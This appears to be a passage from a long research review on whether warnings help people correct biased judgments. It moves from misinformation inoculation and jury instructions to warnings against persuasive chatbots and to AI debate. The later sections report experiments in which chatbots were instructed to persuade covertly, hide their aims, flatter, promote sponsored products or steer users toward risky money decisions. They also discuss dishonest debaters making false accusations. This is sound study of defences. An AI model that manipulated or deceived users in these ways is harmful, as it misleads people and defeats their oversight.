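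Supporters of inoculation have since replied with much more data. In *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 people and found that both games and videos improved discrimination without making people more sceptical in general. But *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, a preprint covering 30 experiments and 30,530 people, found that inoculation and media literacy training did not improve discrimination, and that people who received them called more information false. Teaching people about their biases had no significant effect on either measure.

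In *Helping people spot misinformation*, Stafford finds the reply by Simchon and colleagues persuasive but not decisive, because all 33 experiments came from the same extended research group. If the experiments share a flaw, such as false headlines that are unrealistically easy to recognise, adding more experiments like them won't correct it. He also cites another group's study, *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (2024), as independent evidence that inoculation only makes people more sceptical. The study is less direct evidence than he suggests, because its experiments, with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong, concerned fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation.

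Researchers therefore still dispute whether inoculation improves discrimination, and the size of the two reviews doesn't settle the question. The evidence that Bad News can make people stricter is firmer, because researchers outside the group that developed the game found this effect in both their own data and that group's.

Greater strictness is sometimes justified. In the Victoria experiments, three tweets in four were false, so someone who called everything false would have been right 75% of the time. In everyday life, however, most of the news people see is true, so a general shift towards disbelief will affect true news more often than false news. People may also have little excess credulity to correct. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, combined the results of 67 articles with 194,438 participants and found that people were already better at recognising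 false news as false than true news as true.

### What decides between too little and too much

The obviousness of an influence seems to affect whether people correct their judgments more than it affects how much they correct them. Asking students a few questions about some tones was enough to change how they judged Thomas. But when Ecker and colleagues told readers exactly how misinformation would keep affecting them, the readers still corrected too little.

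People's beliefs about how strong the influence is probably matter more. The reminder raised Thomas's likability by 2 points after "dishonourable" words and lowered it by only half a point after "friendly" ones. Strack and colleagues note that Wyer and his colleagues found the same asymmetry when they told people to disregard information about someone's behaviour. Wyer suggests that people expect others to be fairly good, so they assume that something negative moved their opinion further. The mock jurors corrected more for invalid evidence of guilt than for invalid evidence of innocence, and students told to ignore their feelings about a college official adjusted more when they disliked him. None of these experiments measured people's beliefs about the influence beforehand, so the explanation remains a guess, but the pattern is fairly consistent.

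Trying harder makes people more likely to correct a judgment, but not necessarily by the right amount. The readers whom Gilbert distracted with a stream of digits corrected too little, while Meyers-Levy and Tybout's participants seem to have corrected too much when they had attention to spare. Someone who tries harder to discount a cheerful mood has no better information about how much it affected her. With a headline, though, people can put the extra effort into checking whether it makes sense. This may be why, in *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, paying people to be accurate improved their discrimination without making them stricter.

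How people answer may also affect the result. On a rating scale, they can overshoot the unbiased value as easily as they can fall short of it, and nothing shows them where it is. Strack and colleagues also asked their students to describe Thomas in their own words, and two judges scored how favourable each description was, from 1 to 5. Without a reminder, the descriptions averaged 2.87 after "friendly" words and 1.85 after "dishonourable" ones. With the reminder, they averaged 2.55 and 2.57, so the students who had overcorrected on the rating scales showed no sign of it in their written descriptions.

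## Can jurors and court judges disregard what they have heard?

When jurors in an American trial hear something they should not have, the court judge usually tells them to ignore it. Sklansky, in the *Stanford Law Review*, calls this an "instruction to disregard". A related kind, the limiting instruction, lets jurors use a piece of evidence for one purpose only. For example, they may use a defendant's criminal record to decide whether he is a truthful witness, but not whether he is the sort of person who commits crimes. Either way, the court judge tells jurors about an influence and leaves them to work out how much it has affected them.

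Appeal courts presume that jurors can follow an instruction to disregard what they have heard. One federal court held in 1990 that a defendant can overcome this presumption only by showing an overwhelming probability that the jury could not follow the instruction and a strong likelihood that the effect would be devastating (Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski, 2005, *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?*). But in 1932 Judge Learned Hand called the task a "mental gymnastic" beyond anybody's powers.

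The law keeps some information from jurors because it is likely to mislead them. Other information may be accurate, but the law excludes it because using it would harm something else the law protects, such as a client's freedom to speak openly to a lawyer.

### How well instructions work on mock jurors

Researchers can't rerun a real trial without the inadmissible evidence, so they give volunteers a written, taped or filmed trial and vary what it contains. *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) combined 48 such studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence shifted verdicts toward the side it favoured, and telling jurors to ignore it did not eliminate the shift. Temple Law School's *Pay No Attention to the Man Behind the Curtain* quotes the paper's conclusion that the remaining effect was small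 but "quite robust", whether the evidence favoured the prosecution or the defence.

An instruction can remove much of an influence and still leave a detectable amount, so results like these don't show that instructions are useless, though lawyers sometimes cite them as if they did. Sklansky argues that evidentiary instructions probably work, though imperfectly and better in some circumstances than in others.

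The individual studies disagree more than the average suggests. In some, the instruction made no difference, and in others it completely removed the influence of the evidence. In a few, jurors told to disregard evidence ended up more favourable to the side that had objected to it than jurors who had never heard it. Sometimes the instruction seems to have increased the evidence's influence. Wistrich and his co-authors describe an early example, published by Dale Broeder in 1959, in which 30 mock juries heard a recording about a car accident. Juries that learned the driver had no insurance awarded the injured passenger $33,000 on average, and those that learned he was insured awarded $37,000. A third group, which the court judge told to disregard the insurance, awarded $46,000. Broeder thought the fuss had drawn attention to the insurance. With only 30 juries in three groups, the increase from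 $37,000 to $46,000 could easily be chance.

Jurors may also respond differently to inadmissible evidence depending on which side it favours. In *Inadmissible evidence and juror verdicts*, Thompson, Fong and Rosenhan (1981) showed 288 mock jurors a videotaped trial. Inadmissible evidence affected their verdicts when it favoured acquittal but not when it favoured conviction. This resembles the earlier finding that mock jurors corrected more for invalid evidence of guilt than for invalid evidence of innocence. But the court judge's instructions made no difference to the verdicts, so if the jurors were correcting for the incriminating evidence, the instructions were not the reason.

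### The reason for disregarding

Jurors seem to disregard evidence more readily when they learn that it is unreliable than when they learn that the police broke a rule to get it. In *Inadmissible testimony, instructions to disregard, and the jury*, Kassin and Sommers (1997) gave college students a summary of the trial of a man accused of murdering his estranged wife and a male neighbour. The case against him was weak, but for some students it also included a taped telephone call in which he made incriminating statements to a friend.

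| What the students learned about the tape | Share who found him guilty |
|---|---|
| Nothing (no tape in the summary) | 24% |
| It was admissible | 79% |
| Disregard it, because the police had no warrant | 55% |
| Disregard it, because it was mostly inaudible | 24% |

The tape raised the conviction rate by 55 percentage points when it was admitted as evidence. Calling it illegal reduced that increase by 24 points, and calling it inaudible eliminated the increase.

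The usual explanation is that many of the students who learned that the police had no warrant could have disregarded the tape but didn't want to. They still believed that the defendant had all but confessed, and may not have wanted to acquit a murderer because of a missing warrant. The students who read that the tape was inaudible had no such reason to rely on it.

The two reasons also differ in how they affect belief in the evidence. If nobody can make out what the man said, there is no longer much reason to believe he said anything incriminating. Students given this reason could change their minds about the facts, whereas those in the no-warrant group had to set aside something they still believed when reaching a verdict. That may be harder even for someone who wants to do it, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of motivation.

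An experiment by Golding and Hauselt (1994), which Wistrich and colleagues also describe, suggests that people can't always fully disregard something even when they have a good reason to. Participants rated how nice a teaching assistant was, from 1 to 10. Those who had heard nothing about her gave her 9.33 on average, and those who had heard unflattering remarks from another person in the study gave her 6.58. If the person then said "I probably shouldn't have told you those things", the average was 6.71, which reversed only about 5% of the drop. If the person explained that the remarks had been about someone else, the average rose to 8.09. That reversed only about 55% of the drop, even though participants had no obvious reason to want to keep blaming the assistant for another person's behaviour.

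People can also be motivated by fairness alone. Fleming, Wegener and Petty (1999) found evidence that concern about an unfair procedure can lead mock jurors to disregard information even if doing so makes their judgments less accurate. The jurors seem to have changed their votes without changing their private impressions of the case. That may be enough for a court, which needs a lawful verdict and cannot control what jurors privately believe.

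Across the studies that Steblay and colleagues reviewed, instructions to ignore prosecution evidence worked less well when the court judge gave no reason or said that the police had obtained it illegally. This agrees with Kassin and Sommers, but comparisons between studies are weaker evidence than an experiment because the studies differ in other ways. In a 1995 experiment by Kerri Pickel, however, jurors disregarded the evidence less when the court judge explained the legal reason for excluding it. A legal explanation may remind jurors that nobody disputes the truth of what they heard.

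Fein, McCloskey and Tomlinson (1997) found that incriminating publicity or testimony influenced jurors less, and sometimes not at all, when they had grounds to suspect the motives of whoever had made it public. An ordinary instruction to disregard the information did not have this effect. Suspicion gives jurors a reason to doubt the information itself, so it may work the same way as learning that a tape is inaudible.

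### Sitting court judges

Court judges often hear evidence to decide whether to exclude it, and then decide the case themselves. They have legal training, and presumably more respect than most jurors for the rules that exclude evidence. To find out whether this helps, Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski recruited 265 sitting court judges at five professional conferences. Each read and decided several short cases. In each case, some saw only the admissible evidence, while others also saw something they were not supposed to use. In most cases, this second group first had to rule on whether it was admissible.

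The table compares court judges who never saw the information with those who saw it and ruled it inadmissible. In the settlement cases the judges just received a reminder of the rule, and in the search case they had to decide whether the police were justified in searching a car when no one yet knew what was in it.

| Information to ignore | Decision | Did not see it | Saw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's offer to settle for $175,000 | Average damages | $1,396,000 | $612,000 |
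| Plaintiff's demand for $10 million to settle | Average damages | $808,000 | $2,210,000 |
| Plaintiff's damaging admission to his lawyer | Found for plaintiff | 56% | 29% |
| Sexual history of the woman who reported an assault | Convicted defendant | 49% | 20% |
| Plaintiff's old fraud convictions | Average damages | $778,000 | $685,000 |
| Facts the prosecution had promised not to use | Average sentence | 78 months | 86 months |
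| Drugs and a gun found in the search | Found search justified | 24% | 28% |
| Confession after police refused the suspect a lawyer | Convicted defendant | 18% | 21% |

The first six rows all show an influence, though the effect for the fraud convictions narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. A few very large awards inflate the averages in the settlement cases, but the medians moved the same way. The low offer reduced the median award from $600,000 to $500,000, and the high demand raised it from $700,000 to $1 million.

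The court judges decided for themselves whether to admit the information, so those who excluded it may have differed from those who admitted it. This doesn't explain the larger effects, which remain when every judge who saw the information is counted, regardless of ruling. Of those who saw the sexual history, 8 out of 48 (17%) convicted the defendant. For the plaintiff's admission to his lawyer, the equivalent figure is 10 out of 36 (28%). Both percentages differ slightly more from the results without the information than those in the table do.

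A consultant was suing a film studio for a producer's credit that he claimed its owner had promised him over breakfast. On the tape, he told his lawyer that he had been too nervous to ask for it, a very damaging admission. Some court judges wrote on the questionnaire that they would withdraw from such a case, and one drew an extra box labelled "recuse self" and ticked it. These judges had met Wilson and Brekke's first condition, awareness, but evidently doubted that they could meet the others.

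Wistrich and colleagues consider whether the court judges could have ignored the information but chose not to, to reach what they saw as a just result. That is plausible for the consultant, who had admitted that he had no case, but much less plausible for the settlement talks. No obvious sense of justice would lead a judge to give an injured man more because his lawyer had named a high figure rather than a low one. In that case, the judges were probably unable to ignore the figure or unaware of its influence, so a stronger wish to follow the rules would not have helped much.

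### The two cases without an effect

The suspect's confession included details that the police had not told him, such as where the robber had thrown his mask and gun. Anyone who read it carefully would have been nearly certain of his guilt. Yet 42 of the 53 court judges who excluded the confession acquitted him, about the same proportion as among judges who had never read it. By contrast, more than half of Kassin and Sommers's students convicted based on an illegal recording.

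The samples were small, however. The observed difference of 3 percentage points would not be surprising even if the confession had raised the true conviction rate by as much as 18 points. For the search, the corresponding figure is about 22 points. Wistrich and his colleagues estimated that the search experiment had only a 57% chance of detecting an effect of 20 points. So the confession and the search did not influence these court judges as much as the sexual history did, but they may still have had some influence.

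If they did resist it, nobody knows how. They may have realised that the confession was affecting how they saw the other evidence and demanded stronger proof before convicting. That would correct the verdict but not the impression behind it. In the search case, they may have relied on a rule of thumb, such as never accepting an officer's claim to have smelled drugs as sufficient grounds for a search. Someone who applies a fixed rule doesn't have to imagine how the evening looked to the officer before he opened the car boot, so knowing what was inside has little effect on their decision.

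Another possible explanation is that court judges fear being overturned. An appeal court is more likely to examine a conviction or a ruling on a search than an award of damages or an acquittal. Wistrich and his co-authors think this fits their results, but say they would need more data to confirm it. They doubt that court judges simply take constitutional rights more seriously, since it is hard to see why they would care less about the secrecy of a client's conversations with his lawyer.

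Jurors in a similar position did less well. Jonathan Casper studied how jurors award damages to people who sue the police over illegal searches. A court judge had told the jurors to ignore what the police found, but they awarded punitive damages 52% of the time if the search had uncovered wrongdoing, compared with over 65% if it had not or if they didn't know the outcome (as reported by the Los Angeles Times in *The Nation*, 1988).

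### What a bare instruction leaves out

Jurors who are told to "disregard that statement" learn the source of an influence, but not its direction or size. In the flexible correction model, they must infer both from their own naive theories of bias. Wegener and colleagues worked out what this implies for court judges' instructions. The model predicts that the same instruction will have different effects depending on what a juror believes about the bias.

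A juror told to disregard an inadmissible confession may correct too little if she thinks it barely affected her, or too much if she thinks it affected her strongly. If she corrects by more than twice the confession's actual effect, her judgment will be more biased than if she had ignored the instruction.

Correcting for inadmissible evidence carries the greatest risk of harm when the evidence had little effect to begin with. According to Wistrich and his co-authors, Sue, Smith and Caldwell (1973) found that an inadmissible recording biased mock jurors when the rest of the case was weak but not when it was strong. A juror in the strong case who lowers their estimate of guilt to offset the recording is correcting unnecessarily, and may acquit someone whom the admissible evidence proves guilty.

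*Can Jurors Ignore Inadmissible Evidence*, a 1988 article, reports that jurors sometimes try so hard to ignore prejudicial evidence that they overcorrect and become biased in the defendant's favour. In a 2001 study by Sommers and Kassin, overcorrection was more common among mock jurors who enjoy thinking. Meyers-Levy and Tybout found a similar pattern in their drink-tasting experiments.

This failure differs from the one in Broeder's experiment, although lawyers may call both backfiring. Broeder's juries moved further in the direction that the forbidden information pushed them. Subtracting the wrong amount can't easily explain that, unless the jurors believed that knowing about the insurance had made them award too little. Resentment at being told what to think, or the extra attention that people give to a thought they are trying to suppress, is a more likely cause. Knowing the direction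 and size of the bias would help a juror who overcorrects, but not one who resents the instruction.

The obvious remedy is an instruction that also states the direction and size of the influence, but these can be hard to specify. The direction is usually clear, as when a confession makes a defendant look guilty. But a woman's sexual history might make her account less believable to one juror and more believable to another, who reasons that she had never accused anyone before. The size is harder to state. Kassin and Sommers's tape added 55 points to the conviction rate in a weak case, while Sue and his colleagues' recording added nothing in a strong one, so no standard instruction could give a figure that suited both.

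*Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* (2025) tested a package of measures drawn from psychological theories. In two studies, mock jurors who received the package convicted less often than those who received standard instructions. A lower conviction rate is an improvement only until it reaches the rate among people who never heard the inadmissible evidence, and any further fall would be overcorrection.

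### Do mock trials underestimate real juries?

Most mock jurors decide alone, and their verdicts don't affect a real defendant. Real jurors have much more at stake and talk to each other before they reach a verdict. A court might therefore reply that the experiments are weak evidence about trials.

Higher stakes should make people try harder, but not necessarily to follow the rule. Wistrich and colleagues point out that a real case gives a court judge more reason to respect the law of evidence, but also more reason to stop a dishonest claim. A real juror who believes the defendant is a murderer has a stronger motive to use an illegal recording than a student reading a summary does. Real trials also contain more evidence, which should dilute the effect of any one item. But if that item is the best evidence in the case, as the consultant's admission was, the other evidence may not dilute its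 effect much.

Experiments on deliberation have produced conflicting results. Kerwin and Shaffer (1994) found that juries were less likely than individual jurors to reach a verdict influenced by inadmissible testimony. London and Nunez (2000) found that many jurors who had heard such evidence changed their minds from guilty to not guilty during deliberation. But Hans and Doob (1975) found that deliberation increased the effect of a defendant's criminal record. Broeder's juries also deliberated, yet they gave the largest awards when they were told to disregard what they had heard.

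Majority rule gives a statistical reason to expect both results. Suppose, as a simplification, that a jury of twelve always adopts the view that at least seven of its members held at the start. In Kassin and Sommers's experiment, 24% of individuals convicted without the tape, and 55% convicted when told to ignore it because the police had no warrant. Among juries drawn at random from these two groups, about 1% and 53% would begin with at least seven votes to convict. The 31-point gap between individuals would grow to 52 points between juries. But if inadmissible evidence raised the individual rate from 10% to 20%, fewer than one jury in 200 would begin with seven votes to convict in either group, and the bias would almost disappear from the verdicts.

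Deliberation can hide a bias in a one-sided case and magnify it in a close one. Jurors can also remind each other of the instruction to disregard the evidence, which may make them more aware of the bias and more motivated to correct it. But they can't consult anyone who hasn't heard the evidence, because all twelve have.

### What applies to other adjudicators

A court judge who excludes a true confession is asking for a verdict that may be wrong about what happened. The legally correct verdict is the one the admissible evidence supports, even if that means acquitting a guilty defendant. Ignoring a manipulation, by contrast, doesn't make a judgment less accurate, so an adjudicator who wants the right answer has no reason to rely on it. That makes a manipulation more like the inaudible tape than the illegal one, and results from cases about illegally obtained evidence probably underestimate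 how well people can disregard manipulations.

Courts have the easier task in another respect. A juror told to disregard a telephone call knows exactly what to leave out and can at least try to imagine the trial without it. An adjudicator who learns that a speaker was too fluent can't leave out the fluency, because it is part of every sentence of the argument and there is no version of the speech without it to judge instead.

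The settlement cases may be the best guide to what happens when motivation isn't the problem. The court judges knew which figure to ignore, had just read that it was inadmissible, and had little reason to want to use it. Their average awards were still less than half as large after the low figure and nearly three times as large after the high one. The comparison isn't perfect, since a plaintiff's demand may reflect how badly he has been hurt. But it suggests that trained adjudicators can be far from an unbiased judgment even when they don't want to be influenced and know exactly what the influence is.

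## Does a warning protect people from a persuasive AI?

A warning about a persuasive AI can come before people hear its argument, which psychologists call *forewarning*. Jurors, by contrast, are usually told to disregard something only after they have heard it. In 1977, Richard Petty and John Cacioppo found that students who knew a few minutes ahead what a speaker would argue began thinking of objections before the speech started, and it then persuaded them less. In two meta-analyses in 2003, Wendy Wood and Jeffrey Quinn found that warned people generally resisted a message once they had heard it. Before hearing it, though, some moved slightly towards the position they expected, perhaps to avoid seeming gullible later.

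People who think of objections to a speaker's argument don't need to estimate how far the speaker has moved them, as they would to correct a judgment, because the objections limit the movement. But people can also think of objections to a sound argument.

### A short warning about chatbots

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments that tested a short warning with 3,208 Americans. The paper has not yet gone through peer review. The warning was that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, may emphasise one side of an issue, and can be prompted to persuade or manipulate.

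Participants gave their opinion on a political topic, exchanged at least three messages with a chatbot instructed to change their minds, and then gave their opinion again. The chatbot argued against the participant's first answer, or in a random direction if that answer was between 40 and 60 on a 100-point scale. In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. Their opinion score combined four opinions with a choice between two charities for a $100 donation. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 issues, such as the minimum wage or the death penalty, with Grok 4.5. Some of them saw a warning that also stated whether the AI would try to make them agree or disagree.

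| Experiment and warning | Effect on attitude change (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First, general warning | −1.81 | −2.89 to −0.74 |
| Second, general warning | −3.23 | −6.51 to 0.04 |
| Second, general warning plus direction | −3.50 | −6.93 to −0.06 |

Across both experiments, the warnings reduced attitude change by 48.1% (95% confidence interval 36.8 to 59.5). When Orchinik and Rand averaged points instead of percentages, the reduction was 2.06 points, only about a quarter of the 8.42 points that unwarned people moved on average. The averages weight the two experiments differently, and the 8.42 is very uncertain, so a quarter isn't a better estimate of the reduction than a half.

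The 48% could be too high or too low. It is a weighted average of 32 percentages, and those from the second experiment compare groups of only about 27 people. If an unwarned group moves a lot by chance, the reduction looks both larger and more precise, so it gets more weight and raises the average. But people who give an extreme answer tend to give a milder one when asked again, and the chatbot was pushing them the same way. Some of the 8.42 points are therefore probably not persuasion, and a warning can't reduce that part. The reduction in points is easier to interpret, because the researchers decided at random who saw a warning.

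Trust in generative AI fell 0.83 points more on a 100-point scale among people who were warned than among those who weren't. Chance could explain this difference, though the data are also compatible with a difference of a little over 2 points.

### What the warning supplied

The general warning mainly addressed awareness, one of Wilson and Brekke's four conditions. Adding the direction to the warning made no detectable difference (p = .86), probably because the chatbot revealed it anyway by arguing for one side throughout the conversation. The comparison is also imprecise. Based on a calculation from the published test, stating the direction could have helped or hurt by about 3 points, which is as large as the general warning's effect.

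The warning may also have affected motivation. It mentioned manipulation, which gave people a reason to object to the influence, much as suspicion about a source's motives helped mock jurors discount incriminating publicity. The experiments don't separate this effect from the effect of awareness. Neither warning indicated how strongly chatbots persuade people, so anyone who tried to correct for the influence had to guess how much to adjust.

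About half the attitude change remained after the warning, but that is undercorrection only if the right answer was the one people gave before the conversation. A one-sided chatbot can still present true facts, and someone who learns something about rents may have good reason to support new housing a little more. Questions such as whether murderers should receive the death penalty have no agreed correct answer, and Orchinik and Rand did not score anyone's opinion for accuracy. Their experiments show that warned people changed their views less, but not whether they ended up nearer the truth, because a warning that only made people stubborn could have produced the same results.

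### Knowing that it is an AI

Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to ensure that users know they are dealing with an AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested this kind of notice in the week before the rule took effect. They had 1,500 British adults each discuss one of 60 policies with a chatbot that argued for the policy with facts and evidence and was instructed to hide its aim. One group saw no notice, another saw a prominent "AI-generated" label, and a third saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would defend and the order to hide its aim.

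Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without a notice, 13.1 with the label and 6.3 with the instructions. People learned almost nothing new from the label, because 98% or 99% of every group knew that they had talked to an AI. Among those who had seen no label, 29.5% remembered seeing one.

People who saw the instructions said they argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative. This fits older research on forewarning, but they reported arguing back after they had given their final opinion, so it doesn't establish that arguing back protected them. They wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no notice, so they hadn't simply stopped taking part.

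This result makes Orchinik and Rand's finding more credible, because a different team found a similar reduction in another country with another model. It also suggests that knowing a chatbot's purpose matters more than knowing it is a chatbot. However, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr disclosed the purpose, the method and the concealment together, so any of these might have caused the reduction.

Labels also make little difference to how persuasive written messages are. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies. They told some that an expert AI had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and didn't tell the rest who wrote it. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 points on average. The AI label changed this by about a tenth of a point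 compared with no label, and had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the message was. Nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed it. The researchers ran the experiment in July 2024 and used only one message per policy, all on subjects that few people had firm views about.

Earlier findings were more mixed. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes one experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive if they thought an AI had written them, and another in which disclosing AI authorship barely mattered when the message suited the reader's personality. The results may differ partly because of what researchers measured, since a reader can call an argument unpersuasive because an AI wrote it and still change their mind as much as anyone else.

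### Where warnings have done little

Warnings seem to work less well when people have little reason to resist. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people use either a search page or a chatbot to choose an e-book to receive. The researchers had randomly picked a fifth of the books to be "sponsored". The table shows how often people chose a sponsored book, and a detection score for how accurately they identified the promoted books afterwards.

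| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

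The warning and labels nearly doubled detection, but the 5.7-point fall in sponsored choices could be due to chance. Based on the published standard errors, the true reduction could also be as large as about 12 points, roughly a third of the increase that the persuasive instructions produced over neutral descriptions.

Low motivation is a plausible explanation. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were no worse on average than the others, and a reader who liked the sound of one lost nothing by taking it. Even so, readers may not have fully taken in the warning. When the researchers later revealed which books they had promoted and offered a dollar instead of the book, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points. The drop was just as large among people who had already seen "Sponsored" labels.

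A warning may also fail because people mistake the AI's ideas for their own. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, 2,582 people wrote about social issues, some of them with an AI that suggested how to continue their sentences. The suggestions favoured one side, and the attitudes of people who received them shifted towards that side. According to Scientific American, most did not notice the bias or the change in their own views, and warning them before or after writing did not help. Someone who accepts a suggestion makes the AI's argument part of their own essay. Earlier work on source confusion proposed that contamination is harder to notice when its source resembles one's own thinking. If so, warnings should help least in cases like this.

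### Flagging manipulation as it happens

A tool can point out manipulative passages as they appear, instead of giving one warning in advance. Smith, Rogers and colleagues (2026) tested such a tool in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* with 488 Americans who asked a chatbot for advice. The chatbot had a hidden and harmful aim, such as steering someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. After its third reply, 238 participants saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, they saw a tag on every reply that used a manipulative tactic, and could click on the tag to see the phrase, the name of the tactic and the aim it might serve.

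Beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim without the tool and 3.3 points with it, a reduction of 78%. People with the tool also rated the advice as more biased (5.55 out of 7, compared with 4.30). They confronted the chatbot about its motives in only 4.6% of their messages, disputed what it had told them in 28.4%, and offered no resistance in 40.5%.

The remaining 3.3 points may not be undercorrection, because Smith and colleagues offered people topics on which their initial belief and confidence were lowest, and unusually low ratings tend to rise when people give them again. If the ratings would have risen by 3.3 points anyway, the tool removed all of the chatbot's influence, and if they would have risen by more, people overcorrected. The experiment had no group that talked to an honest chatbot or to no chatbot, so we can't tell which happened.

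The tool also had access to something a real one would lack, the chatbot's own plan, in which the chatbot chose a tactic before writing each reply. When Smith and colleagues tried to detect tactics from the text alone, two of them agreed only moderately on 100 replies, and an AI classifier agreed with them little more than expected by chance.

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) used a classifier that read only the text. Its 150 participants used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. In ten of its 28 replies, the chatbot had instructions to use a technique such as flattery or favouring one brand. Two groups read a briefing on these techniques first. For two other groups, a cartoon dog beside the chat barked and showed a question about the reply when the classifier detected a technique. One of these groups could dismiss the question,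 while the other had to write an answer before continuing. All participants could flag suspicious messages.

| Group (30 people each) | Followed manipulative suggestions | Flagged manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing, then writing an example | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Dog, question can be dismissed | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Dog, answer required | 63.0% | 0.7% |

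Only the group that could dismiss the question followed significantly fewer suggestions than the group without help. That group didn't differ significantly from the group that had to answer, so the result doesn't establish that writing an answer made the warning less effective. With 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed moderate effects.

The groups did not differ significantly in flagging or in their later ratings of how much manipulation there had been. Poonsiriwong and colleagues conclude that recognising manipulation and resisting it may be separate, which would be a problem for an account in which awareness comes before resistance. But flagging was optional, and someone who has just watched a dog bark at a message may see little point in flagging it as well.

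Following a suggestion was not always a mistake, because a restaurant is no worse for being recommended with a compliment. But one choice did have a better answer, since the hotel the chatbot favoured cost more and had lower ratings than one nearby. Half the people without help chose the chatbot's hotel, compared with 13% of those who could dismiss the dog's question. The numbers are small, 15 people against 4, but this result comes closer than the opinion studies to showing that a warning improved a judgment.

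### What happens to accurate advice

All these tests of warnings and flags used an AI instructed to steer people, so they can't show how much the same measures would reduce the influence of good advice. Orchinik and Rand leave this question to future work. Their finding about trust in AI only partly addresses it, since people can keep their general opinion of AI while giving less weight to what a chatbot has just told them. Warnings about news articles can make people reject true details along with false ones, which is known as the tainted truth effect.

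AI Watchdog's false alarms show how this could happen in a conversation. People in the group that could dismiss the question saw an average of about four alerts each on replies where the chatbot had not been told to manipulate. These made up nearly a third of the group's alerts. Human coders found manipulation in only 2% of such replies, so most of these alerts were probably mistaken. People also made choices after some of these replies, but the published analysis covers only the manipulative suggestions.

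Suppose a chatbot moves people 8 points in every conversation, towards the truth in some and away from it in others, and a warning halves the movement in both. As with the grant reviewer's full deduction, the warning then helps on average only if more than half the conversations are misleading. If one in ten were, the warning would leave people 3.2 points further from the truth on average. To help at that rate while still preventing 4 points of movement in each misleading conversation, it would have to reduce the movement in each accurate one by less than about half a point.

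## Can the judge of an AI debate correct for manipulation once it is pointed out?

Irving, Christiano and Amodei hoped that in an AI debate, an honest opponent would expose the flaws in a false argument, so the judge wouldn't have to find them alone. The same hope applies to manipulation. If one debater covers a weak argument in technical vocabulary, the other can point this out and the judge can discount it. In 2019, Irving and Amanda Askell called for experiments on how well people judge arguments between adversaries, and Liu and colleagues describe their experiment as building on that call.

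### What an accusation gives the judge

An opponent's accusation easily meets Wilson and Brekke's first condition, awareness. The opponent can even quote the offending sentence, which is impossible in a general warning given before the debate.

It is less certain that the judge will be motivated to correct the bias. A judge who wants the right answer has no reason to rely on a trick, but she may not see it as a trick. If she thinks experts naturally use technical terms, she will take jargon as a sign of expertise, and if she thinks long answers are thorough, she will give credit for length. The accuser therefore has to persuade her that the jargon is empty, which is harder than showing that it is there.

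A debater who complains of a trick also implies that it biased the judge toward the other side. This is probably right in most cases. But if the jargon irritated the judge, she would be biased against the speaker who used it, and discounting his argument further would make that bias worse.

A judge who hears a debater accused of manipulating her with jargon still doesn't know how much the jargon swayed her. To work that out, or to set the jargon aside, she would need a plain version of the speech, which she doesn't have.

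When the judge has to pick a winner, the size of her correction matters only if it affects who wins. Suppose she leans towards the first speaker, and his jargon accounts for 5 points of that lean. If she leans 8 points his way, an accurate correction leaves her at 3 and he still wins. If she takes off 10 points instead, he loses a debate he would have won without the jargon. If she leans only 3 points his way and takes off 2, he still wins, but only because of the jargon. Correcting makes no difference to the verdict in lopsided debates, but it can do good or harm in close ones. If judges' leanings are spread evenly, correcting does more good than harm as long as they take off less than 10 points, which is twice the bias, the same limit that applies to ratings.

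### False accusations

A dishonest debater can also accuse an honest one of manipulation. If the judge believes the accusation, she corrects for a bias that isn't there and moves away from the right answer.

How much a judge can learn from an accusation of manipulation depends on how often dishonest debaters make false ones. Suppose every debate has one honest and one dishonest debater. The dishonest debater manipulates in 40% of debates, and the honest one always points this out and never makes a false accusation. If dishonest debaters make no false accusations either, the judge can trust every accusation. If they make false accusations in 10% of debates, 80% of all accusations are true. At 40%, only half are true, and an accusation no longer helps the judge tell which debater is honest.

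A debater trained to win has a reason to push that rate up as long as accusations win verdicts. The judge can hold it down only by checking accusations and penalising the false ones. Some are easy to check, such as the accusation that a speech is twice as long as it needs to be. It is much harder to tell whether a technical term is empty or necessary, and if the judge doesn't understand the subject, she may have to ask the debaters.

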